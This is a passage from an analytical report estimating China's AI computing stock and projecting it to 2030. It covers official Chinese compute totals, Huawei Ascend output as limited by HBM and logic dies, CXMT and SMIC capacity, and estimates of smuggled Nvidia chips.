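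Inference and training together need at least 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumed that only 20 per cent of China's chips are working at any moment, with the rest in transit, in reserve, newly installed or idle between jobs. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives a total stock of about 2.8 million H100e.

Corvino and Zakaria compared results only after finishing, so neither adjusted his figure to match the other's. Their agreement is still weak evidence, because Corvino's total depends largely on his assumption that 20 per cent of the chips are working, which he based on conversations and commonly quoted figures. The total would be 1.9 million if the share were 30 per cent, and 5.6 million if it were 10 per cent.

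The calculation also appears to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are idle overnight or between training runs. By Corvino's figures, about 271,000 chips are working at an average moment (237,000 on inference and 34,000 on training), and dividing that by 0.2 gives 1.4 million. Since Chinese companies can run their workloads on rented chips, it is also unclear whether to compare the result with the 2.8 million total or with the 1.8 million in China. The demand estimate is therefore no reason to narrow the range around the baseline.

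### The official Chinese total

A reader asked ChinaTalk whether an official speech changed its estimate. The speech put China's AI compute at 1,590,000 PFLOPS at the end of 2025. One PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the 16-bit speed of one H100. The total would therefore be about 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit operations.

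The National Data Administration, the Chinese agency that publishes the total, has since specified that the figure is for FP16 (16-bit) precision. It did so in its annual report, released in June 2026, according to Gao (2026) in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*. The industry ministry uses the same total, which its vice minister gave in January as 1,590 EFLOPS (1,590,000 PFLOPS), according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026).

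The precision of each figure needs checking, because the National Data Administration has not always used the same one. Its report for the previous year, *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), gave 280 EFLOPS at 32-bit precision for computing of all kinds. The two figures measure different things, so dividing 1,590 by 280 does not show that China's AI compute grew 5.7-fold in a year.

Converting the total to H100e is also slightly rough. Epoch AI compares chips by their "dense" speed at 8-bit precision. Chipmakers also advertise a "sparse" speed, usually twice as high, which chips reach only when many of the numbers in a calculation are zero. Any facility that reported sparse speeds would inflate the national total. Some owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to report them, which would make the total too low.

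The official total is for computing capacity in China, so it should be compared with the 1.8 million baseline, and it is about 12 per cent lower. We can see only part of how the government arrived at it. Gao (2025) reports in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* that the national monitoring system covered 857,000 PFLOPS in December 2025, a little over half the total. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the system covered 1.37 million of 1.88 million PFLOPS by the end of March 2026. The rest of the total must come from other records.

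The research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur give a still lower estimate. They expect 2,576.5 EFLOPS in 2026, up 87.9 per cent, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* (2026). That implies about 1,370 EFLOPS in 2025. Even so, the official total supports the baseline better than Corvino's estimate does, because it appears to come from counting facilities and does not depend on a guess about how many chips are idle.

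The official total is less reliable as a measure of growth. People's Daily's *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* gave 788 EFLOPS for the end of June 2025, so the total doubled in the following six months. The increase is equivalent to about 800,000 H100e, or 44 per cent of the compute that ChinaTalk counted in China. Some of it may come from chips that owners had bought earlier and only then installed, or from facilities that had not reported before. The total had reached 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September 2026, according to WAM's *China's digital industry revenue rises 14.8%* (2026). A projection that uses this newer total must also start in September 2026, or it will count nine months of growth twice.

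### Old, broken and scattered chips

ChinaTalk counted the chips that China has acquired without subtracting those that have since worn out. This hardly affects the 2025 baseline, because removing every A100 and A800 and the few AMD chips of the same generation would lower it by about 100,000 H100e, or less than 6 per cent. At least three quarters of the baseline consists of Huawei chips, H20s, AMD's equivalents of the H20, and smuggled chips, and China acquired nearly all of these in 2024 or 2025.

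Retirement matters more by 2030. Most of the baseline will be gone by the end of that year if chips last five years, and nearly all of it will still be running if they last seven. Petrie and Aarne estimate that older chips stop being useful at the frontier after 2.7 to 3.9 years, but an outdated chip can still work. Chinese owners who can't easily buy replacements have a reason to keep theirs longer than American owners would. A projection can account for retirement by removing a fixed share of the old stock each year. Removing 5 per cent a year would leave 79 per cent of the baseline in mid-2030, and removing 10 per cent would leave 62 per cent.

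Smuggled chips may fail sooner, because Nvidia would not service the clusters that contain them. Zakaria considers it an open question how well other engineers can repair them, and he gives no failure rate. If a tenth of the smuggled chips failed each year and nobody could fix them, the loss would be about 45,000 H100e in the first year and 170,000 by mid-2030, or 9 per cent of the baseline. Even under this pessimistic assumption, the loss is smaller than the uncertainty about how many chips smugglers brought in.

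The number of chips that can train one model together is a larger problem. CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, writes in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025) that pre-training a large general model requires a cluster of about 10,000 chips or more, while smaller data centres are adequate for inference and for refining models. It also found that use varies widely between centres, and that those led by local governments and state-owned investors in particular need to become more useful.

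By the end of 2025 China had 42 clusters with at least 10,000 chips. If each had exactly 10,000, they would hold 420,000 chips in total. That would be about 140,000 H100e if all the chips were Ascend 910Bs and 420,000 H100e if all were H800s, or 8 to 23 per cent of the baseline, though some clusters are probably much larger. Matching Grok 4's training compute in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation would take about 160,000 H100e, or sixteen clusters of 10,000 H800s.

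Chip quality narrows the choice further. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that AI work divides easily among many chips, so China could make up for slower chips by using more of them. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that a single total hides important differences between chips. Corvino thinks Chinese developers need their best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Nvidia models, for training. The A100s, A800s, H800s and smuggled chips in Zakaria's count come to about 670,000 H100e, or 37 per cent of the baseline.

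Scattered or slow chips should stay in the baseline. They are still part of the pool, and their owners could move them into larger clusters or use them for inference, which would free better chips for training. It is clearer to keep the stock at 1.8 million and multiply it by a separate usable share to estimate what a single training run could use.

### Halving and doubling the baseline

A factor-of-two error in either direction would put the baseline at 0.9 or 3.6 million H100e, a wider range than the 1.1 to 3.0 million above. To show how this would affect the 2030 figure, we assume the whole pool grows 1.5x a year until we give each source its own growth rate. This is close to the 50.3 per cent a year that IDC and Inspur project for China's AI compute. Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026) reports that the industry ministry is aiming for 9,800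 EFLOPS by 2030, which implies growth of about 1.44x a year from the end of 2025.

If the pool grows 1.5x a year, it rises from 1.8 million H100e to 11.2 million by mid-2030. For each of the three frontier paths, the table divides the pool by the number of H100e needed for the frontier training run, again assuming a 90-day run at 40 per cent utilisation. It also assumes that every chip in the pool could be used in the run.

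| Frontier growth | Ratio from 0.9 million | Ratio from 1.8 million | Ratio from 3.6 million | Time for the requirement to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x a year | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 12 months |
| 3x a year | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 7.6 months |
| 4x a year | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 6 months |

Halving or doubling the baseline does not move the pool across a ratio of 1 on any of the paths. At fourfold annual growth, the frontier requirement doubles every six months, so doubling the pool reduces its lag by only six months. It delays the date when the pool first falls short by more, about eight and a half months, because the pool is growing too.

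The table doubles the yearly additions along with the baseline, so even these shifts are too large if only the baseline is wrong. If China already has an uncounted 1.8 million H100e but adds the same number of chips each year as before, the pool in mid-2030 would be 13.0 million instead of 11.2 million, even if none of the extra chips had worn out. At fourfold frontier growth, that is a shift of a little over a month.

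## Projecting China's own chip production

Chinese-designed chips made up about half of the compute in China at the end of 2025. Their share will probably rise as the older Nvidia chips wear out, and their supply does not depend on American licences. Huawei designs most of them. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes logic dies for these chips, and CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is starting to make HBM. The number of finished chips is limited by whichever is in shorter supply, logic dies or HBM.

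### The bottleneck calculation

An Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, has two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in one package. A factory with enough dies for a million chips but enough memory for only half a million can finish half a million at most, less those it spoils in assembly. So

chips = min(dies / 2, stacks / 8) × packaging yield,

where min means the smaller of the two numbers and packaging yield is the share of assembled packages that work. Multiplying by the H100e of one chip, about 0.79 for a 910C, gives the compute.

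*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives inputs for two cases. By their count, Huawei obtained 2.9 million dies from TSMC, and Chinese firms bought 13 million foreign HBM stacks. For 2026 they expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, while China's most advanced factories could have supplied dies for over 5 million 910Cs. The table applies the 80 per cent packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes.

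| Parts available | Dies | Stacks | Chips the dies allow | Chips the stacks allow | Finished chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign stockpile | 2.9 million | 13 million | 1.45 million | 1.63 million | 1.16 million | 920,000 |
| Chinese parts, 2026 | 10 million | 2 million | 5 million | 250,000 | 200,000 | 160,000 |
| Chinese parts, twice the dies | 20 million | 2 million | 10 million | 250,000 | 200,000 | 160,000 |
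| Chinese parts, twice the stacks | 10 million | 4 million | 5 million | 500,000 | 400,000 | 320,000 |

If China uses only domestic parts, memory limits its chip output, so doubling the memory supply would double output even with no additional dies. Extra dies from an SMIC expansion would add nothing, so a report of one is no reason to raise a forecast while memory is the scarcer part.

The stockpile row is commonly misread in two ways. The first is to count dies as chips. Each 910C contains two dies, so 2.9 million dies make at most 1.45 million 910Cs, not 2.9 million. The second is to treat the row as yearly output, when it is a one-time total that Huawei used up over about two years. Entering it for every year from 2026 to 2030 would add about 3.7 million H100e that were never produced.

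The dies and stacks in the formula must be working ones. An analyst who starts from wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make many dies at once, has to apply die and stack yields before using the formula, and should not apply either again afterwards.

Most of the stockpile dates from the months before the HBM controls took effect. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung alone sold 11.4 million stacks to China, including 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement in December 2024 and its compliance deadline. Huawei paid about $500 million for the TSMC dies it bought through Sophgo.

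Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of the 13 million memory stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. In late 2024 and 2025 the company made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, which take four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, which take eight. Those chips contain about 6.1 million stacks, and packaging losses raise the number used to 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 350,000 more 910Cs, or 280,000 after packaging losses. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up these stacks and the foreign dies during 2026.

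### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 estimate is the sum of the number of chips that each source of memory can support.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile | 430,000 | 339,000 |
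| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The number of 910Cs exceeds 280,000 because, in Epoch AI's model, HBM smuggled in 2025 went into that year's chips, which left enough stockpiled stacks for another 150,000. Epoch AI publishes the total of 880,000 H100e but not a breakdown by chip. In the last column, each 950 is counted as half an H100 and the rest of the total is assigned to the 910Cs, which comes to 0.79 H100e each. ChinaTalk's count for 2025 implies nearly the same value.

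About 57 per cent of the compute probably relies on memory that China can make itself, but only 14 per cent on Chinese HBM. Half of Epoch AI's total is a company target, although the Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. In spring 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported that Huawei aimed to make 750,000 950PRs, with full-scale shipments only in the second half of the year.

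The number of chips nearly doubles between 2025 and 2026, but their total compute grows only about 1.6-fold because a 950 does less arithmetic than a 910C. Huawei replaced the 910C's two dies of about 665 square millimetres with two of about 400, probably because smaller dies are easier for SMIC to make.

The 950 is about half as fast as an H100 at FP8, an 8-bit format, delivering 1 PFLOPS to the H100's 1.98. Huawei advertises 2 PFLOPS for the 950, but that is at FP4, a 4-bit format, so comparing it with the H100's FP8 speed overstates the 950's relative performance. Comparing TPP avoids this error because the 950's TPP is 8,000 in either format, half the H100's 16,000. The 910C has no native FP8 mode, so its speed has to be compared with the H100's at 16-bit.

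According to Epoch AI, Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, with a combined computing power of 23 million H100e. That is about four times as many chips as Huawei will make, and Nvidia's are nearly seven times as fast on average. Huawei's output in computing power is therefore less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the ends of the ranges most favourable to Huawei.

Matching a single training run takes much less compute than matching Nvidia's output. Huawei's output for 2026 alone is more than five times the 160,000 H100e needed to match Grok 4's training compute in 90 days. Huawei's chips may perform worse than their H100e figures suggest, because their software is less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia chips, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help.

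### The possible dip in 2027

Once the foreign HBM runs out, Huawei loses the memory for 339,000 H100e a year. How much of this CXMT can replace depends on how many wafers it devotes to HBM, which is made of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 per cent in 2028, plus all of the HBM from XMC, a smaller maker with a tenth of CXMT's HBM output.

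Epoch AI allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing the chip, so chips finished in 2026 use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT's production rises steadily, that is a little over 100,000 wafers. Multiplying its monthly rate at the end of 2026 by twelve would give 360,000, but CXMT reaches that rate only in December. Epoch AI says that accounting for the gradual rise and the five-month delay cuts its estimate for 2026 by a factor of four. Five months may be too short for the logic dies. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate of about eight months from wafer to packaged Ascend at SMIC, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC.

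Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output using only domestic HBM could reach just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. The comparable figure for 2026 is the 121,000 H100e in the table. Growth at a constant rate would give about 350,000 in 2027, but CXMT's HBM wafer output grows fastest early in the period, which would put the 2027 figure closer to 500,000.

Both figures are well below the 880,000 H100e produced in 2026, so a projection based only on domestic HBM shows a sharp dip. If Huawei also keeps making 950PRs at the 2026 rate and smuggled HBM keeps arriving at the same pace, the 2027 total is 770,000 to 920,000 H100e, roughly the same as in 2026. Whether output dips therefore depends mostly on how long Huawei keeps selling chips without HBM, such as the 950PR.

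News from autumn 2026 suggests the shortage has already begun. In September Huawei raised the indicated price of the 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20 to 50 per cent above quotes from two months earlier, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. The price of the older 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. Memory has become more expensive worldwide, so prices alone can't show how many chips Huawei is failing to make.

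In late October, the Chinese memory maker CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, the type of memory in many current Nvidia chips, within two months. But only 20 to 30 per cent of its output was usable, compared with about 70 per cent at the South Korean market leader SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. In tests, the memory performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. A month later, Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet.

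That is hard to reconcile with making 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026. Those chips would need about 1.2 million good stacks, at four stacks each and 80 per cent packaging yield. Huawei sells the memory in its 950 chips under its own brand names and does not say who makes it, so some production may have gone unnoticed. If all 240,000 chips were delayed until 2027, output in 2026 would fall by 14 per cent and the dip would be shallower.

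### What could raise output by 2030

Epoch AI also made a rough estimate for 2030 under optimistic assumptions. It assumed that by the end of that year China's memory makers would together process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30 per cent of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make about 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

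The estimate assumes much faster chips as well as a much larger supply of memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will make only the Ascend 980 in 2030, and that chip speed will have doubled with every generation since the 950. Huawei has not published specifications for the 980. If it has the same ratio of FP8 to FP4 speed as the 950, each chip would be worth about 4 H100e, and 12 to 18 million H100e would require 3 to 4.5 million chips. The corresponding figure for 2028 is about 1 million Ascend 960s, each worth 1 H100e. The projection therefore has speed per chip growing by a factor of 4 between 2028 and 2030, and the number of chips by a factor of 3 to 4.5.

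The growth of CXMT's memory production is the better supported of the two assumptions. In 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to process 490,000 wafers a month in 2030. Morgan Stanley now thinks it could reach 500,000 by 2028, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). CXMT can pay for the expansion, since it raised 66.6 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock exchange in July and made a profit of 54.4 billion yuan in the third quarter.

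But 2 million wafers a month is well above most forecasts for the whole country. Epoch AI cites estimates of 1.4 million by the end of 2030, which would lower Huawei's output to 8 to 13 million H100e if nothing else changed. Epoch AI also thinks CXMT's own HBM wafers could reasonably increase tenfold from the end of 2026. Applying that growth to the whole country gives 7 to 10 million H100e.

Estimates differ more on the share of wafers that goes to HBM. SemiAnalysis's numbers imply 8.6 per cent of CXMT's DRAM capacity in 2026, 13 per cent in 2027 and 20 per cent in 2028. Gao reports for the Korean news site OhmyNews that CXMT planned to devote 20 per cent to HBM in 2026, which would be about 70,000 wafers a month instead of 30,000 on the same total capacity. The low yields and the late start of HBM3E suggest that CXMT has not achieved this in usable memory. The company also has little commercial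 reason to convert its production lines faster, because it is making record profits on ordinary DRAM.

If CXMT raised its HBM3E yield from 25 to 70 per cent, each wafer would produce 2.8 times as much usable memory. Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 already includes some improvement, so multiplying it by 2.8 would count that improvement twice. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that mass production could start in 2027. Until then, the yield on a small trial line is weak evidence of whether a full factory's yield will be high or low.

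Huawei is also working on its own HBM. At an engineering conference in 2027, it will describe a design with twice as many data pins per unit area as the HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). The method bonds whole wafers, five to a stack, instead of joining individual dies. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), a Russian report on the design, warns that this could hurt yields and raise costs. Yields could fall because a maker who bonds whole wafers can't discard bad dies beforehand. If 90 per cent of the dies on each wafer work, only 59 per cent of five-layer stacks do (0.9⁵).

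US controls limit CXMT's access to advanced chipmaking tools but leave gaps. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and could still buy leading equipment from Japanese suppliers to make the vertical connections through an HBM stack. They believe well-designed controls could greatly slow the conversion of ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) also describes import restrictions on critical equipment as an obstacle to CXMT's expansion. A projection to 2030 should therefore include a case in which the US and its allies close the gaps.

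Huawei competes for memory with Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, which are all increasing production of their own AI chips. If Huawei gets a smaller share, its output falls, but the pool of compute shrinks only to the extent that the other companies produce less compute per gigabyte than Huawei does.

### Whether SMIC can supply the dies

Manufacturing defects are scattered over a wafer at random, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. The yield, or share of dies that are usable, is about e^(−D × A), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre smartphone die with a 70 per cent yield. At the same defect density, the yield for 800-square-millimetre dies would be 12 per cent.

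By that formula, about 18 per cent of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, and 35 per cent of the 950's 400-square-millimetre dies. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer. Ignoring wasted space at the edges, a standard 300-millimetre wafer would yield about 19 working dies for the 910C or 62 for the 950. Making the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would then take about 3,600 wafers a month, allowing for packaging losses.

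SMIC can make many more wafers than that, though estimates differ. Patel and colleagues put its capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they call this conservative. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to increase its capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 a month, and then reach 500,000 by 2030. A fivefold increase to 100,000 implies a starting capacity of about 20,000, less than half of Patel and colleagues' figure. Even the lower figure would be more than five times what the 950s need in 2026. SMIC also makes smartphone processors on the same lines, but it could reassign some of that capacity, and Huawei is adding two factories of its own.

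Dies could become scarce by 2030. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and its next manufacturing process will fit only about 20 per cent more transistors into the same area. If speed rose only in proportion to the number of transistors, an Ascend 980 eight times as fast as a 950 would need about 6.6 times as much silicon, or 5,300 square millimetres. Making 3 to 4.5 million of them a year would take roughly 37,000 to 56,000 wafers a month, assuming that half of each wafer ends up in working dies. Better circuit design and faster clocks would reduce the number of wafers needed, and packaging losses would increase it.

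SMIC might have that capacity by then, but each package would hold more than six times as much silicon as today's, and one bad component can ruin the whole package. To reach Epoch AI's estimate of 12 to 18 million H100e, Huawei would therefore have to solve a difficult packaging problem and get 18 times as many HBM wafers, so the estimate is better treated as the upper end of a projection.

Epoch AI's comparison with Nvidia also shows the constraint shifting from memory to chip performance. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from domestic makers, and Nvidia's chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte. By 2028 the memory gap falls to 11 times, while the gap in computing per gigabyte grows to 9 times. Huawei could narrow the gap in computing per gigabyte by putting less memory on each chip, but it would then need more logic silicon to use the same amount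 of memory.

### LogicFolding

Huawei's longer-term plan for getting more out of SMIC's process is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of logic on another and joins them through dense copper contacts. The transistors stay the same size, but a package can hold more of them in the same area, and some signals travel a shorter distance. Huawei reports that a partly folded 2026 smartphone chip has 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor. By 2031 the company hopes to match the density of a process several generations ahead of SMIC's.

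According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 990 will be the first Ascend chip with LogicFolding, in 2030, so very few such chips could be in use by the middle of that year. Large AI dies are also much harder to stack than smartphone dies. If 70 per cent of smartphone dies work, about half of randomly matched pairs will have two working dies. For an 800-square-millimetre die, the yield is 12 per cent, so fewer than 2 per cent of pairs will. Testing the dies before bonding would avoid much of this loss, but only if Huawei bonds separate dies rather than whole wafers.

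China can import most of the bonding machines, because US controls do not cover them. But LogicFolding needs at least as many logic dies for the same amount of computing, so it does not relieve a shortage of SMIC wafers. Nvidia is expected to ship a stacked chip in 2028, on a much denser TSMC process. A projection to 2030 can leave LogicFolding out.

### Chips without HBM, and smuggled memory

Huawei's 950PR avoids the HBM shortage, probably by using something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. Epoch AI infers the type of memory from the chip's bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, less than half the 950DT's, and from a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Huawei, however, calls the memory a kind of HBM.

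The slower memory matters more for some tasks than for others. When a language model reads a user's request, it processes many words at once and does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches, so the logic die stays busy. When it writes its answer, it has to fetch its parameters again for every word, so a chip with slow memory spends most of its time waiting for data. Huawei sells the 950PR for reading requests and the 950DT for writing answers and for training.

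Patel and colleagues judge slower memory unsuitable for the leading models because modern reinforcement learning generates a lot of text. Gao is more optimistic because storing a model's parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the bandwidth the model needs. The 950PRs belong in the pool because, like other slow chips, they can take over inference. But for estimating how much of Huawei's 2026 output suits a large training run, about 500,000 H100e is a better starting point than 880,000.

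Huawei's published plans up to 2029 include no more chips of this kind. The company could still extend the line if HBM stays scarce, and CXMT's growing output of ordinary memory would make that possible.

The other supplement is smuggled HBM, which Epoch AI estimates is enough for 80,000 950DTs in 2026. The estimate is based on unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory. Epoch AI assumes the excess revenue came from smuggled HBM sold at $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

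Recent prices cast doubt on the conversion from revenue to memory at $15 per gigabyte. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by the technology news site The Information, in which a Shenzhen broker said that the price of one unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. A 24-gigabyte stack costs $360 at $15 per gigabyte, which fits last year's price, but $4,000 works out to about $167 per gigabyte. If the distributors charged close to that, the same revenue would represent about a tenth as much memory. They probably charged less than the final price in Shenzhen, so the actual amount of memory is likely between the two estimates.

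South Korean customs data give a second, equally rough indication. By May 2026 officers had found trade violations worth about $560 million, about a third of them in strategic goods that included chips, according to *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026), another Russian report. If that whole third were HBM, it would be enough, after packaging losses, for about 100,000 950DTs at $360 a stack or about 9,000 at $4,000 a stack. The data cover only detected violations, and most of the goods may not have been memory.

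Demand for smuggled memory will probably continue. According to Stan's summary of The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. Both memory makers say they comply with the export rules. The article relies on anonymous sources and gives no volumes. If the article is accurate, Huawei doesn't expect CXMT to meet its needs in 2027, which supports the more cautious forecasts of Chinese HBM.

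The price of HBM limits how far smuggling can grow. One chip needs six to eight HBM3E stacks, which now cost about $4,000 each, or $24,000 to $32,000 in total. Epoch AI tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from domestic makers. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100e, still only 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI put the cost at more than $40 billion and considered the case implausible. At the current price per stack, the memory would cost more than $400 billion.

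### From Huawei to all Chinese chipmakers

The pool also includes chips from Huawei's competitors. One of them, Iluvatar CoreX, doubled its shipments to ByteDance this year, reaching 100,000 chips, according to The Standard. The projection below estimates China's total output by dividing Huawei's output by its share of the national total. Adding the competitors' announced targets to Huawei's would count the same HBM several times, because the companies are competing for one limited supply. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share at 80 per cent, which makes China's total output for 2026 about 1.1 million H100e. The projection lowers the share to 75 per cent in 2027 and 70 per cent from 2028, in line with Epoch AI's expectation that Huawei will get a smaller part of CXMT's memory.

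| Year | Low (H100e) | Central (H100e) | High (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.1 million | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| 2027 | 0.5 million | 1.1 million | 2.0 million |
| 2028 | 1.4 million | 2.0 million | 3.5 million |
| 2029 | 2.0 million | 3.5 million | 8.6 million |
| 2030 | 2.9 million | 6.0 million | 21 million |

On the low path, chipmakers have only Chinese HBM from 2027. Huawei's output follows Epoch AI's estimate up to 2028. National output then only doubles by 2030 because tighter equipment controls slow CXMT.

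The central path adds 950PRs and smuggled HBM at their 2026 rates, so production levels off in 2027 instead of falling. For 2030, it starts from 15 million H100e, the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range. It then assumes that the number of HBM wafers grows tenfold from the end of 2026 instead of 18-fold, and that the Ascend 980 is half as fast as Epoch AI assumed. This lowers Huawei's projected 2030 production to about 4.2 million H100e.

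The high path assumes that CXMT produces twice as much HBM in 2028 as Epoch AI expects, and that Huawei reaches the full 15 million H100e in 2030. For the remaining years on the central and high paths, and for 2029 on the low path, the projection assumes even growth between the estimates on either side.

From 2026 to 2030, yearly output grows an average of 1.3x a year on the low path, 1.5x on the central path and 2.1x on the high path. These are growth rates of the flow, so they can't be used directly as p in the growth-ratio test. The range is much wider in 2030 than in 2028 because nobody has yet published a specification for the chip that would provide most of the increase.

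## Projecting smuggled chips and rented foreign compute

Most smuggled and rented chips come from American designers, so the memory shortage that holds back Chinese factories does not limit their supply. Foreign enforcement does. Chips already smuggled into China keep working after officials close the route that brought them in, but Chinese users who rent chips in Malaysia or Japan lose access when the operator ends the contract.

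### How researchers estimate smuggling

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that reporters and prosecutors have found. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS estimated the 2024 total by multiplying the number of dealers in banned chips in China by the number of chips each one sold. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses the same ranges as they did, 38 to 150 dealers selling 204 to 12,000 chips each. The logarithmic midpoints of those ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips, close to the CNAS median of about 140,000. Errors in the two inputs multiply, so the CNAS 90 per cent range is wide, from 20,000 to 800,000 chips.

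The number of dealers is much better known than sales per dealer. Selling banned chips is legal inside China, so dealers can look for customers openly. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. Estimates of sales per dealer come from interviews with a few dozen dealers at most.

Epoch AI reasoned that every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so it estimated the total from both ends. To estimate diversion, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The alleged Supermicro plot (141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore (111,000 H100e), make up 89 per cent of that compute.

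Neither figure is proven. US prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, but in the indictment they explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of the servers reached China. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for.

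Epoch AI estimated the total by dividing known cases by a detection rate, the share of smuggling that comes to light. Its median estimate of that rate is 25 per cent, chosen partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The total depends more on this rate than on any single case. If 150,000 H100e of the alleged diversion is real, a detection rate of 80 per cent implies a total of about 190,000 H100e, and a rate of 10 per cent implies 1.5 million. Epoch AI's range for diversion is nearly the same, 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 530,000.

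To estimate smuggling from resales, Epoch AI extended the CNAS method to 2025. It allowed for much larger dealers between April and July, when the US had blocked the H20, and assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers reporters could find. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e. The published figure of 660,000 is a weighted blend of the two results. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because five cases appear in both lists and some of the chips reporters saw on sale may have come from Supermicro.

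| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

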